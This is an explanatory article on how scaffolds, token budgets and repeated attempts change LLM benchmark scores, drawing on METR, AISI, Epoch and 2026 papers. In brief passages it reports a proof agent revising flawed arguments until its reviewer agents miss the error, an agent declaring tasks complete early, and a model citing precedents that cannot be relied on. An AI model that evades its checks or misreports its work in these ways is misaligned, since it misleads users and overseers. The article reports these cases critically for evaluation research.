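In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro attempted 48 research-level maths problems twice, once through the web app and once in Epoch's scaffold, and solved six each time. Together, the two runs solved eight different problems. If the model had had the same one-in-eight chance of solving each problem, two independent runs would have solved about 11.

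Attempts can depend on each other more directly. When a model tries again within one conversation, its earlier answers are part of its input, and it may repeat them. At temperature 0, a setting that makes the model choose the most probable next token, it writes nearly the same answer every time unless the prompt changes.

Selecting the correct answer from many attempts is also difficult. Majority voting fails when p is 0.02, unless the wrong answers are so varied that none occurs more than once or twice. A judge that makes occasional mistakes isn't much better. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of a hundred attempts, about two correct answers and five wrong ones pass, so picking one of these at random gives a correct answer only 29% of the time. A thousand attempts would give the same 29%, because the number of wrong answers that pass grows in proportion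 to the number of correct ones. The costly verifier in the 2023 survey has the same weakness.

How much a poor selector lowers scores depends on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit up to 999 answers to a task and gave credit for the best one. When only the first or last answer counted, in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, because models kept a correct answer once they had found it. A small pilot suggested that using a language model as a judge could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

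### More frequent success, or more problems solved?

Tools and feedback can change p itself. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a HotpotQA question that depends on a passage about George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. In the original scaffold, the follow-up search restated the question, and the model never reached the passage in 128 attempts. In an improved scaffold, the follow-up search used the name that the first search had found. The model then reached the passage 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

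The model had arguably not learned anything. It could already read the passage and answer from it, but the old scaffold never gave it the passage. Still, no realistic number of attempts with that scaffold would have revealed the 95% success rate.

Kim and colleagues wanted to know how common such cases are. They call a gain "expansion" if the model solves more tasks at least once. They reserve "elicitation", in a narrower sense than usual, for more frequent success on tasks it could already solve. To improve the scaffolds they used Meta-Harness, a method in which a coding agent (here Claude Opus 5) reads the code, scores and logs of earlier versions and proposes revisions, up to 40 per run. The weights of the model doing the tasks stayed fixed. The method optimised scaffolds for three kinds of task:

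- Text classification, with GPT-OSS-20B. The original scaffold put labelled examples in the prompt. The optimised one built a memory from the same pool of examples and retrieved the relevant ones. A single scaffold served three benchmarks.
- HotpotQA, with Qwen3-8B. The original scaffold searched twice and answered from summaries of the results. Optimisation changed how it composed queries, handled evidence and produced answers, but left the search engine alone.
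- AppWorld, in which an agent operates simulated apps by writing code, with GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort. The original scaffold was a simple ReAct loop.

They then ran the old and new scaffolds 64 times on every classification task and 128 times on every other task. They estimated pass@k as the chance that k runs drawn at random from a task's n runs include at least one success. For a task with c successes, this is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For comparison, they tested a larger model, or the same model at higher reasoning effort, in the original scaffold.

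| Classification benchmark | One attempt, before and after | Within 64 attempts, before and after | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease (diagnosis) | 82.1%, 84.7% | 95.8%, 94.8% | 3 | 5 |
| LawBench (criminal charges) | 18.9%, 44.0% | 53%, 56% | 7 | 4 |
| USPTO (chemical reactants) | 6.3%, 9.6% | 28%, 32% | 7 | 3 |

On LawBench, the new scaffold more than doubled GPT-OSS-20B's chance of success on one attempt, putting it well above the larger GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 28.0% in the original scaffold. But the larger model solved more tasks once both had at least 11 attempts, and it ended at 60%, compared with 56% for the smaller model. About five-sixths of the smaller model's gain on one attempt came from tasks it had already solved at least once.

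Luck is nonetheless an unlikely explanation for the seven newly solved LawBench tasks. They added 4.6 points to an average over 100 tasks, so the model must have succeeded on about two-thirds of its attempts at them, after failing all 64 times in the old scaffold. The seven newly solved USPTO tasks added only 0.19 points, which implies success on about 3% of attempts. At that rate, the model would fail all 64 attempts at a task about one time in six, so it could probably already solve some of the seven in the old scaffold.

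How a gain shrinks as k grows is weaker evidence than these counts. Suppose a scaffold raises p from 10% to 30% on every task. The gain is 20 points at one attempt and almost nothing at 64, only because the model solves nearly every task by then with or without the scaffold.

#### When harder problems become less solvable

On HotpotQA, one optimised scaffold raised Qwen3-8B's average success above that of Qwen3-32B in the original scaffold. On the hard questions, the optimised scaffold also did better than the original on a single attempt, but it solved fewer of them within 128 attempts, a loss that the average does not show.

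This case came from a run with looser limits on searches and model calls, and it did not recur in the two main runs. In the main runs, the optimised scaffolds solved 70.7% to 73.2% of the hard questions within 128 attempts, compared with 70.7% for the original scaffold and 78.0% for the 32B model. These percentages are consistent with a set of 41 questions, which would mean that the optimised scaffolds solved at most one more question than the original and the 32B model solved three more. A reversal on so few questions shows that averages can hide a loss, but not that such losses are common.

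The finding of no gain on hard questions looks better supported. None of the 40 scaffolds proposed in one run matched the 32B model on these questions at any number of attempts. Kim and colleagues also repeated the optimisation with more hard questions. Success on one attempt rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model, but the number of hard questions solved within 128 attempts didn't change.

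On AppWorld's hard tasks, by contrast, the optimised scaffolds raised the share solved within 128 attempts from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%, and the better scaffold matched the same model's score at high reasoning effort. Kim and colleagues suggest that scaffolds can add more when the model can act, look at the result and act again, because a better scaffold can then obtain information that the original never reached. In text classification, a scaffold can only rearrange what the model already has.

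The scaffold optimised for classification also transferred poorly to other benchmarks. On three new ones, the share of tasks solved within 64 attempts fell by between 6 and 11 points. One cause was a rule in the scaffold's code that chose the prompt by the number and length of the labels. For Banking77, a set of customers' questions to a bank, the rule chose a prompt that allowed several labels. That suits LawBench, where one case can involve several charges, but Banking77 accepts exactly one label per question. When a customer living in the United States asked for a new card, the question was given two labels, and the answer was marked wrong even though one of them was correct.

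Some apparent gains in ability may only reflect better-formatted answers. HotpotQA's exact-match scorer rejected "Marcy Playground was formed first" because the expected answer was "Marcy Playground". Exact matching also placed Qwen3-32B below the smaller Qwen3-8B on a single attempt. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using a more lenient scorer in their comparisons.

### What a scaffold offers and what the model uses

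A scaffold can offer a model more and still lower its score, because the model may use the new options badly. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, divide a scaffold's value in a way that captures this:

J = C − M.

J is the return that a model gets in the scaffold. It counts rewards such as task success, less any costs of acting and a penalty for departing from the behaviour of a reference model. C is the ceiling, the best return that any way of choosing actions could achieve in that scaffold. M is the mismatch, the return that this particular model loses because it chooses differently. Mu and colleagues show that

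M = τ/(1 − γ) × the average of KL(Π‖Π*),

where Π gives the model's probabilities for each action, Π* gives the best ones, and KL measures how far the two are apart. The average runs over the decisions the model actually faces, with less weight on later ones. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ sets how quickly later steps lose weight.

The ceiling does not depend on the model's weights, so it can be far above what a weak model achieves. Further training in the same scaffold can reduce the mismatch but cannot change the ceiling. Changing the scaffold can change both, and it helps a fixed model only if the ceiling rises by more than the mismatch does.

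Mu and colleagues tested this on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks for which they could calculate the best actions exactly. They trained Qwen3.5-2B in one scaffold and then reversed the order of the fields in its input. The model's success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%, even though the contents, the available actions and the best choices stayed the same, and so did the best achievable success rate. When they instead showed the menu of actions as a list, the model succeeded 86.0% of the time.

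They also gave the model a new action that performs two clicks at once. This raised the ceiling slightly but raised the mismatch about ten times as much, so the model did worse. After further training with the new action, it did better than both the original model and a copy that had received the same amount of extra training in the old scaffold. Someone testing the new scaffold with fixed weights would have rejected it, and only someone who could train the model could get the improvement.

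#### One model in five coding scaffolds

For a more realistic test, Mu and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B, with its weights frozen, in five coding scaffolds on Terminal-Bench Lite. Its accuracy ranged from 47.9% to 64.1%. Nobody can calculate the best possible actions for open-ended coding, so they estimated both terms by using the choices of a stronger model, GPT-5.6luna, as a substitute.

| Scaffold | Estimated ceiling | Estimated mismatch | Ceiling minus mismatch | Accuracy |
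|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 0.431 | 0.134 | 0.297 | 64.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.631 | 0.335 | 0.296 | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 0.590 | 0.382 | 0.208 | 54.7% |
| Pi coding-agent | 0.383 | 0.206 | 0.177 | 51.3% |
| DeepAgents | 0.261 | 0.429 | −0.168 | 47.9% |

Terminus-2 came first despite a middling ceiling because the model lost little performance in using it. DeepAgents came last partly because it required nearly three times as many model calls as Terminus-2, and each call gives the model another chance to make a bad choice.

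The difference between the two estimates ranks the five scaffolds in the same order as accuracy does, which neither estimate does alone. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the estimates come from three tasks, the top two scaffolds differ by 0.001, and the margins on the accuracy figures, which run from 2.6 to 7.8 points, overlap for neighbouring scaffolds. The differences also can't serve as predictions of accuracy itself, since one of them is negative. The exact results on MiniWoB++ support the idea better than the coding estimates do.

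The decomposition partly answers whether scaffolds create new abilities. A scaffold can raise a fixed model's score by making new things possible or by suiting the model's existing habits, and the score combines both effects. The 16-point spread for Qwen3.5-9B is therefore weak evidence of which of the five scaffolds would be best for another model.

### What a larger budget buys

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how quickly the returns fall as a model works for longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the testing company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the tokens allowed per attempt added about the same number of points to the success rate. If S is the success rate and B the budget,

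S ≈ a + b × log₂(B),

with a and b fitted to the data. To illustrate the stakes, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That would be 5.4 points per doubling. At the same rate, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

Such a curve has no obvious plateau until the score approaches 100%, but each further point costs more than the last. The absolute cost was still low in AISI's tests, where runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

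As the budget for each attempt grows, the cost per success (the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed) first falls and then rises. When the budget is tiny, almost no run finishes, so nearly all the spending is wasted. When it is very large, the extra spending mostly prolongs runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. Someone who wants many successes cheaply should choose a budget near the one with the lowest cost per success, but someone who needs only one success may reasonably spend far more on each attempt.

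Longer tasks need larger token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions and a week-long task needs billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and makes a model's time horizon look too short. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased AISI's estimate of the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14.

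The upper figure of 14 hours is shaky because it extends the fitted curve beyond the longest task in the suite, which AISI says takes a person 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so the suite can hardly show what a larger budget would add for models that strong.

#### Where the returns run out

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, extended the tests to other subjects. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, using a single simple scaffold. The scaffold summarised old material when the context grew long, and in half of the runs it gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right. The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the usual level to the highest one tested. The last column shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

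| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Highest tested | Gain in points | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

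Scores on Terminal-Bench seem to rise little with a larger budget, but the highest budget was less than half a doubling above the usual one, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, the budget doubled more than nine times and scores hardly rose, so the curve appears to be flat in this scaffold. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, each worth more than eight points, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

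AISI suspects that extra computation helps most where the model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. The model can't do this in medical conversations. SWE-Bench Pro fits this explanation less well, because software can be tested and extra computation still helped only a little. AISI also acknowledges that METR's results suggest gains may not continue at high budgets for every software task.

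Some of these tests gave the model feedback that a real user couldn't supply. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it didn't. Even the 9.3-point gain assumes that someone picks out the best submission afterwards. Users don't normally know the correct answer to a question they ask, so they can't provide this feedback, but a computer often can for code or a formal proof.

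A fixed token budget can also go into several shorter attempts instead of one long one. At the highest budgets, splitting the tokens among ten attempts raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with at least one correct answer from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath the share rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. An attempt that stops at half a million tokens can't produce a proof that needs a million, so splitting the budget can reduce p to zero on the hardest problems.

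Newer models generally gained less from restarts and got further in a single long run. Epoch AI saw a related pattern on FrontierMath Tier 4, where all the models tested before GPT-5.2 Pro had together solved 13 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in one run, including four that no model had solved before. Earlier models had missed these four over many attempts, although nobody had run those models hundreds of times.

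#### Budgets that agents leave unspent

Raising a model's budget doesn't help if the model stops before using it up. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the model got no feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench, where it ended 65.5%. If performance stays flat as the budget grows, the model may therefore have stopped with most of its budget unused, either because it couldn't find a different answer or because the scaffold gave it no reason to look for one.

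Agents that use more of their computing budget tend to score higher. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared 312 runs, holding the model and its coding agent fixed within each pairing, and found a correlation of 0.55 between the share of the budget used and the score. This doesn't show that making an agent use more would help, since an agent that is making progress has a good reason to continue. The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget had not given up either, since all of them carried out the full 40 experiments they were allowed, using methods that needed less compute.

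*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) directly tested the effect of a token limit. It gave agents a budget of 5 million tokens to turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable artifacts, and 21 of 60 runs hit the limit. When those 21 ran again without the limit, some agents improved substantially, but most agents fell short mainly for other reasons. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for instance, often declared the task complete early in the run.

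Models can also make the opposite mistake. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BAGEN* that frontier models kept using tokens on tasks they were unlikely to finish, when they could have warned the user. Stopping early saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs. A scaffold that manages effort well would have to prolong some runs and cut others short, and deciding which to prolong is again a selection problem.

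### The AI co-mathematician

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician combines most of these methods. A coordinating agent divides a problem into several lines of work, each with agents that search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. Reviewer agents check the results and send back anything they find wrong. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the system solved 23 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, or 48%, then a record. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it builds on, had scored 19%, which corresponds to nine. Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers saw neither.

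The system had to settle on one final answer per problem, so the 48% includes the work of selection, unlike a pass@k score. Three of the problems it solved had defeated every system tested before. The gain of 29 points is nevertheless an upper estimate of what the scaffold's design contributed:

- Epoch's standard scaffold, which produced the 19%, limits the number of tokens. The co-mathematician had no such limit and could work on a problem for up to 48 hours.
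- Its proof-writing agent could call Gemini Deep Think, a stronger reasoning system, so the set of models wasn't quite fixed.
- *AI co-mathematician* includes no result for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same amount of computation spread over repeated attempts.

Examples from the developers' set of 100 research problems suggest that tools account for some of the improvement. In a problem about geometric tilings, the system translated the central question into a form that a standard logic solver could handle, then used the solver to answer it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think, each working alone, attempted a purely theoretical solution, which was far harder. On a problem in representation theory, the system looked up the exact statements of the theorems it needed, while the other two tried to use more general ones.

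The reviewers are the weak point. When an agent can't repair a flawed argument, repeated review sometimes leads it to a version whose error the reviewers no longer detect. The developers call this relatively rare, but it is a worse form of the imperfect judge problem. The agent revises its answer in response to the judge's objections, so more rounds of review can make a false proof more convincing.

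A human expert can sometimes find a useful idea in a proof that the system has rejected. The mathematician M. Lackenby gave the system an open question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of unsolved problems in group theory. It produced a proof that one of its own reviewers rejected. Lackenby read the rejected proof, thought its strategy very clever and saw how to fill the gap. The system then wrote out a complete proof.

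## Do the gains shrink as scaffolds mature?

People who say that scaffolding has little left to give a fixed model may mean any of three things:

- Current designs have converged, so switching from one good scaffold to another hardly changes the score.
- More effort on these designs pays little.
- No better design exists.

These claims need different evidence. Comparing finished scaffolds can show that they have converged. Showing that further effort adds little requires keeping the model fixed and tracking results as developers work on its scaffold. Neither test covers scaffolds that nobody has written, so neither can show that no better design exists.

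### Commercial scaffolds against METR's own

In the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critic argued that METR's set-up was "almost certainly worse" than two commercial coding scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and credited those products with much of the recent improvement in everyday use. METR replied in the comments that it had tested both.

METR published its most careful comparison of scaffolds in February 2026. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared their time horizons with those it had already measured in its own scaffolds, ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. ReAct is a simple loop. In Triframe, one instance of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out the one with the highest rating. Codex is a simple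 loop like ReAct, with a better file editor, while Claude Code can start extra agents to search or plan. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, and each developer tuned its product for its own models.

Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

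These percentages are win rates, meaning the share of bootstrap samples, not tasks, in which one scaffold had the longer horizon. Each sample imitates a repeat of the experiment. The tester draws results at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, so some tasks drop out and others count more than once. The tester then recalculates both horizons, and repeats the process many times. A win rate near 50% means that the winner depends on which tasks happen to be in the test. By the usual standard, only a rate above 97.5% or below 2.5% is significant. Triframe beat Codex in about six out of seven samples, which favours METR's scaffold but could still be chance.

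A win rate also doesn't show how large a difference is. A scaffold could win every sample by a tiny margin, or might win only two-thirds of them with an advantage that is large but erratic. METR concludes that the choice of scaffold doesn't make a huge difference for these two models, though noise could still hide a moderate one.

A shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain the result. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task in both scaffolds, and GPT-5 had 16 million. Opus 4.5's performance in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

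#### Tools built for use with a person

People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as they go, whereas METR's agents work alone. METR saw signs of this mismatch in the transcripts. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a report that offered further help, though there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor only at the last step of a four-step plan, and submitted it anyway. On another task, it used most of its limited queries on a script that never printed the answers.

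METR calls its adaptations of both products rough and thinks small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, could help moderately. So the critic may still be right about everyday use, where a person can catch such mistakes.

METR's choice of models and scaffolds may also have favoured its own scaffolds over the commercial products. In preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each commercial product with the better of its own two scaffolds for that model. METR also used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might work much better in Codex, though METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon.

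An earlier result supports that doubt. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model in the Codex line, it measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in its own scaffold, but its preliminary estimate in the Codex scaffold was under an hour. The two runs used somewhat different tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but there was no sign that the Codex scaffold brought out extra ability.

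These results resemble METR's 2024 finding that its best scaffold raised GPT-4's success rate from 30% to 38%, an increase that was also not statistically significant. They seem to conflict with the 36 points Opus 4.5 gained on CORE-Bench when it was switched to Claude Code, and with the gaps of 20 points or more on GAIA. One explanation is that a poor starting scaffold can lower a model's score a lot, while several reasonable ones perform about equally well. ReAct may have hindered Opus 4.5 less than CORE-Bench's own scaffold did.

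### Similar scores at different costs

In *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, the Belgian research centre imec found the same pattern with smaller models. It compared three popular coding scaffolds, each with its default settings, on 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The costs in the table cover chip rental for all 64 tasks.

| Scaffold | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 31 solved, about $9 | 33 solved, about $23 |
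| Claude Code | 33 solved, about $10 | 32 solved, about $45 |
| Pi | 28 solved, about $10 | 32 solved, about $45 |

The largest difference in success is five tasks, which could be due to chance. But with GLM-5.3-Flash, Codex cost half as much as the others. It sent the model 192 million tokens of input, compared with 480 million for Claude Code, and the model wrote about half as much in reply. With Qwen3.8-27B the saving was small, so the saving depends on both the model and the scaffold. The figures for Pi leave out runs in which an agent got stuck in a loop until a four-hour limit ended it, so someone who used Pi without watching for this would pay more.

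The cost difference affects ability when money or time is limited. If each attempt costs half as much, a user can afford a second attempt at every task.

The METR and imec results support a narrow version of the claim that designs have converged. Popular coding scaffolds seem to reach similar accuracy with capable models on self-contained software tasks. Their costs and structures have not converged, and Triframe and Codex work quite differently. Nor is accuracy similar across scaffolds for every model. In the comparison by Mu, Shen and Shu, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B varied by 16 points across five coding scaffolds.

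### Thirty-five releases with one model

Testing whether continued work on a scaffold improves its results requires comparing its versions over time, not different products at one moment. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code CLI, Alibaba's open-source coding scaffold, all with the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B. They ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench.

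The success rate ranged from 23% to 39% and averaged 30.5%. Later releases tended to do slightly better, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant (rank correlation 0.21, p = 0.23). Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. Prompts got longer and conversations took more rounds, and these effects multiply because the scaffold resends the prompt every round.

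#### How much of the variation is chance?

The two runs of a task agreed 87.7% of the time, which gives a rough idea of the noise. If two runs disagree 12.3% of the time, the average variance of a single result is half of that, or 0.0615. Each release's score averages 100 results, so its standard error is

√(0.0615 / 100) ≈ 2.5 points.

With errors of that size, the scores of 35 equally good releases would typically span about 10 points. The observed span was 16, so some releases were probably better than others, but chance could account for much of the variation. A steady improvement of three or four points over the whole period could also have gone unnoticed.

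For the same reason, Ben Sghaier and colleagues' claim that success peaked early and never recovered isn't a safe conclusion. They report 39.0% for v0.0.14, one of the first releases, but elsewhere give 39.4% for the much later v0.4.1.

#### What the developers were working on

The flat trend is weak evidence about the effect of trying to raise the success rate, because much of the work had other aims. One large change added support for other languages, and another restructured how the program streams its input and output. The project had more than 300 automated tests, but none ran the agent on a coding benchmark or checked its token use. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that v0.1.5, released a day after v0.1.4, had the same 26% success rate but used 52% more tokens. The new version, which passed every automated test, had rewritten search tools and showed tool output to the model differently.

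Other features of the experiment may have hurt the later releases' results. Each task had a ten-minute limit, and later releases needed 18% more calls to the model, so they may have run out of time more often. Later releases may also work better with newer Qwen models than with the one in the study.

The results therefore show that months of ordinary product development can fail to make a fixed model solve more bugs, but not what the developers would have achieved in that time if they had measured success and worked to improve it.

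### A scaffold editor trained on results

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-R1*, tried something closer to that. They trained a model with 9 billion weights to repair the scaffold around another model, Qwen3.5-9B, whose weights stayed fixed. One round of training works like this:

1. The fixed model attempts a batch of tasks in its present scaffold.
2. The editor reads a summary of the failures and writes eight alternative patches. A patch can change what the model sees at the start or before a decision, correct or block an action, or step in when the model stalls.
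3. The fixed model repeats the whole batch with each patch, including the tasks it had already solved.
4. The editor's reward for a patch is the average change in the results, and training makes the more successful kinds of patch more likely.

For a batch of n tasks, the reward is

Δ = (1/n) × Σ (Rᵢ′ − Rᵢ),

where Rᵢ is the result on task i before the patch and Rᵢ′ the result after it. A patch that fails to run gets zero.

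Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B itself on the tasks, trained a new editor for the improved model, and measured the gain again. The tests were WebShop, ALFWorld (household chores described in text) and DBBench (questions that require using a database).

| Benchmark | Original model, before and after patches | Fine-tuned model, before and after patches |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 40.6%, 53.2% | 71.2%, 84.0% |
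| WebShop | 31.2%, 42.2% | 42.6%, 43.0% |
| DBBench | 61.0%, 65.3% | 63.7%, 65.7% |
| Average | 44.3%, 53.6% | 59.2%, 64.2% |

The average gain fell from 9.3 points to 5.0 after fine-tuning. The patches added about as much on ALFWorld as before, but their gain on WebShop fell from 11 points to almost nothing. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model what the WebShop patches used to supply, while the ALFWorld patches addressed problems that remained after training.

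The patches also worked on tasks the editor hadn't seen. The editor wrote one patch from ten failures on each benchmark, and that patch raised success on 1,270 other tasks by 8.9 points. This test used the original model, so it doesn't show whether the 5-point gain after fine-tuning would also carry over to new tasks.

#### A second try as the alternative

Every use of the editor requires a first run to collect failures, so it is fair to compare it with giving the model a second try at the tasks it failed. Shao and colleagues include a method in which the model reflects on a failed attempt before trying again. It solved 55.8% of the tasks within two attempts, slightly more than the 53.6% with the patches. They don't rank the two together because the rules for counting success differ. But someone who only wants a given set of tasks done, and can tell which attempts failed, might do just as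 well with retries. Unlike a retry, the patch can also be used on other tasks later.

The same doubt applies to automated scaffold improvement generally. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) cites work in which automated improvement did not reliably beat repeated sampling or step-by-step refinement at an equal budget, although scaffolds that change did beat their controls on ARC-AGI-3. It also warns that real improvement is hard to tell apart from fitting the scaffold to the tasks used in the search. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, simple methods of designing agent scaffolds matched or beat much more sophisticated ones, so a more elaborate search may add little even where some search is worthwhile.

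The quality of the editor matters too. Shao and colleagues found that much larger models did worse than the trained editor when they were only prompted to write patches. The best of them, GLM-5.2, averaged 48.8%. When two others each had to write a single patch for unseen tasks, success fell by 4.3 points with Qwen3.5-397B and by 0.4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If a team's revisions stop helping, the team may have run out of good ideas even though the scaffold could still be improved.

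Gains in points also have to shrink as scores approach 100%. *HarnessX* (2026) reports that automated editing improved 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 14.5 points on average. One of the smallest gains, 1.1 points, came where the model already succeeded 93.5% of the time, so no scaffold could have added more than 6.5 points.

So some kinds of extra effort add little, but not all do. Unmeasured product work brought no clear gain, while edits rewarded for their results still improved a small open model. Neither study shows how much sustained, measured work would add to a frontier model in a good commercial scaffold.

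### Training the scaffold's behaviour into the model

Scaffolds may also seem to stop helping because the next model has learned the behavior they added. If a scaffold makes a model plan before it acts, the model's developer can train the next model to plan without being told. That next model then does well in a simple loop, and the old scaffold adds little.

Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, did this deliberately with Qwen3-8B. Their method, a form of distillation (training one model to imitate the output of another), has four steps:

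1. The model answers a question without the scaffold.
2. The scaffold runs the same model through a longer procedure. For classification, it retrieves similar labelled cases, drafts an answer and checks the draft against further cases. For maths, it writes a plan and then solves the problem.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads what the scaffold produced and rates each token of the answer from step 1.
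4. Training moves the model's own choices towards those ratings.

After training, the model works without the scaffold. Zhao and colleagues then put the scaffold back to see whether it still helped. The table gives their results for predicting criminal charges and for naming types of chemical reaction. The results for criminal charges are F1 scores, which balance missed charges against wrong ones.

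| Version | Criminal charges (F1) | Reaction types (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.3 | 30.1% |
| Original model in the scaffold | 60.2 | 79.0% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 90.0% |
| After training with the scaffold | 69.5 | 90.8% |
| The same trained model, back in the scaffold | 68.4 | 83.6% |

Before training, the scaffold added 4.9 points on charges and 49 on reactions. After training, it lowered those scores by 1.1 and 7.2 points. On four sets of maths problems, the trained model solved an average of 69.5% within eight attempts without the scaffold and 69.1% with it.

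In one legal case that Zhao and colleagues examined, the trained model compared several charges when it worked without the scaffold. The scaffold interfered with this comparison by retrieving similar cases that clustered around an obvious but wrong charge.

The model had learned the scaffold's way of reasoning more than its contents. In samples of its legal answers, the share citing a specific past case rose from 7.5% early in training to 97.5% late in training, although the prompt no longer contained any cases. The habit improved the scores, but the cited precedents can't be relied on.

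The reaction result is weaker evidence than it looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 90.0% without any scaffold, so nearly all of that gain came from practice on labelled examples. The difference on criminal charges, 69.5 against 62.4, is better evidence that the model learned something from the scaffold itself. Zhao and colleagues also reported each method's best score during training, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

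#### What training can't absorb

Zhao and colleagues point out that training can teach a model to plan, check its work or compare cases, but it does not replace real-time use of a tool.

Some procedures may also be too long for a model to carry out in one pass. Gai and colleagues argue that a model able to perform every step of a scaffold may be unable to represent the whole computation by itself. This would fit their finding that a small model trained on the scaffold's transcripts did worse than the scaffold. But longer reasoning can compensate for this limit. On modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), a model that had learned to write longer chains of thought matched and then exceeded a model that wrote shorter ones but used a verifier-guided search. In such cases, the model takes over work from the scaffold, but the work still requires run-time computation.

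Developers have good reasons to move a scaffold's benefits into the model through training where they can. *Harness-Zero* (2026) describes a scaffold in which an agent reviews every action before it happens. On one set of chemistry tasks, an attempt took 237 seconds in this scaffold and 100 in a simple coding scaffold. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model trained with the Harness-Zero method and run in a general scaffold can beat the original model in the specialised one. The trained model keeps over 80% of the behaviours that had appeared only in the specialised scaffold.

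The idea predates today's coding agents. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) covers MAGDi, which trained a smaller model on discussions among several models so that the discussion was no longer needed. *EDGE* (2026) adds a filter, training the model to imitate its assisted behaviour only when the assistance improved the result.

Anthropic may have trained much of the useful behaviour into Opus 4.5, which could help explain why Claude Code gave it no clear advantage over ReAct. METR's comparison can't confirm this, and outsiders don't know enough about how Anthropic trained the model to check. The explanation is also about changes from one model to the next. An older model's weights don't change, so a scaffold that helped it before still helps it by the same amount.

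### Could a much better scaffold exist?

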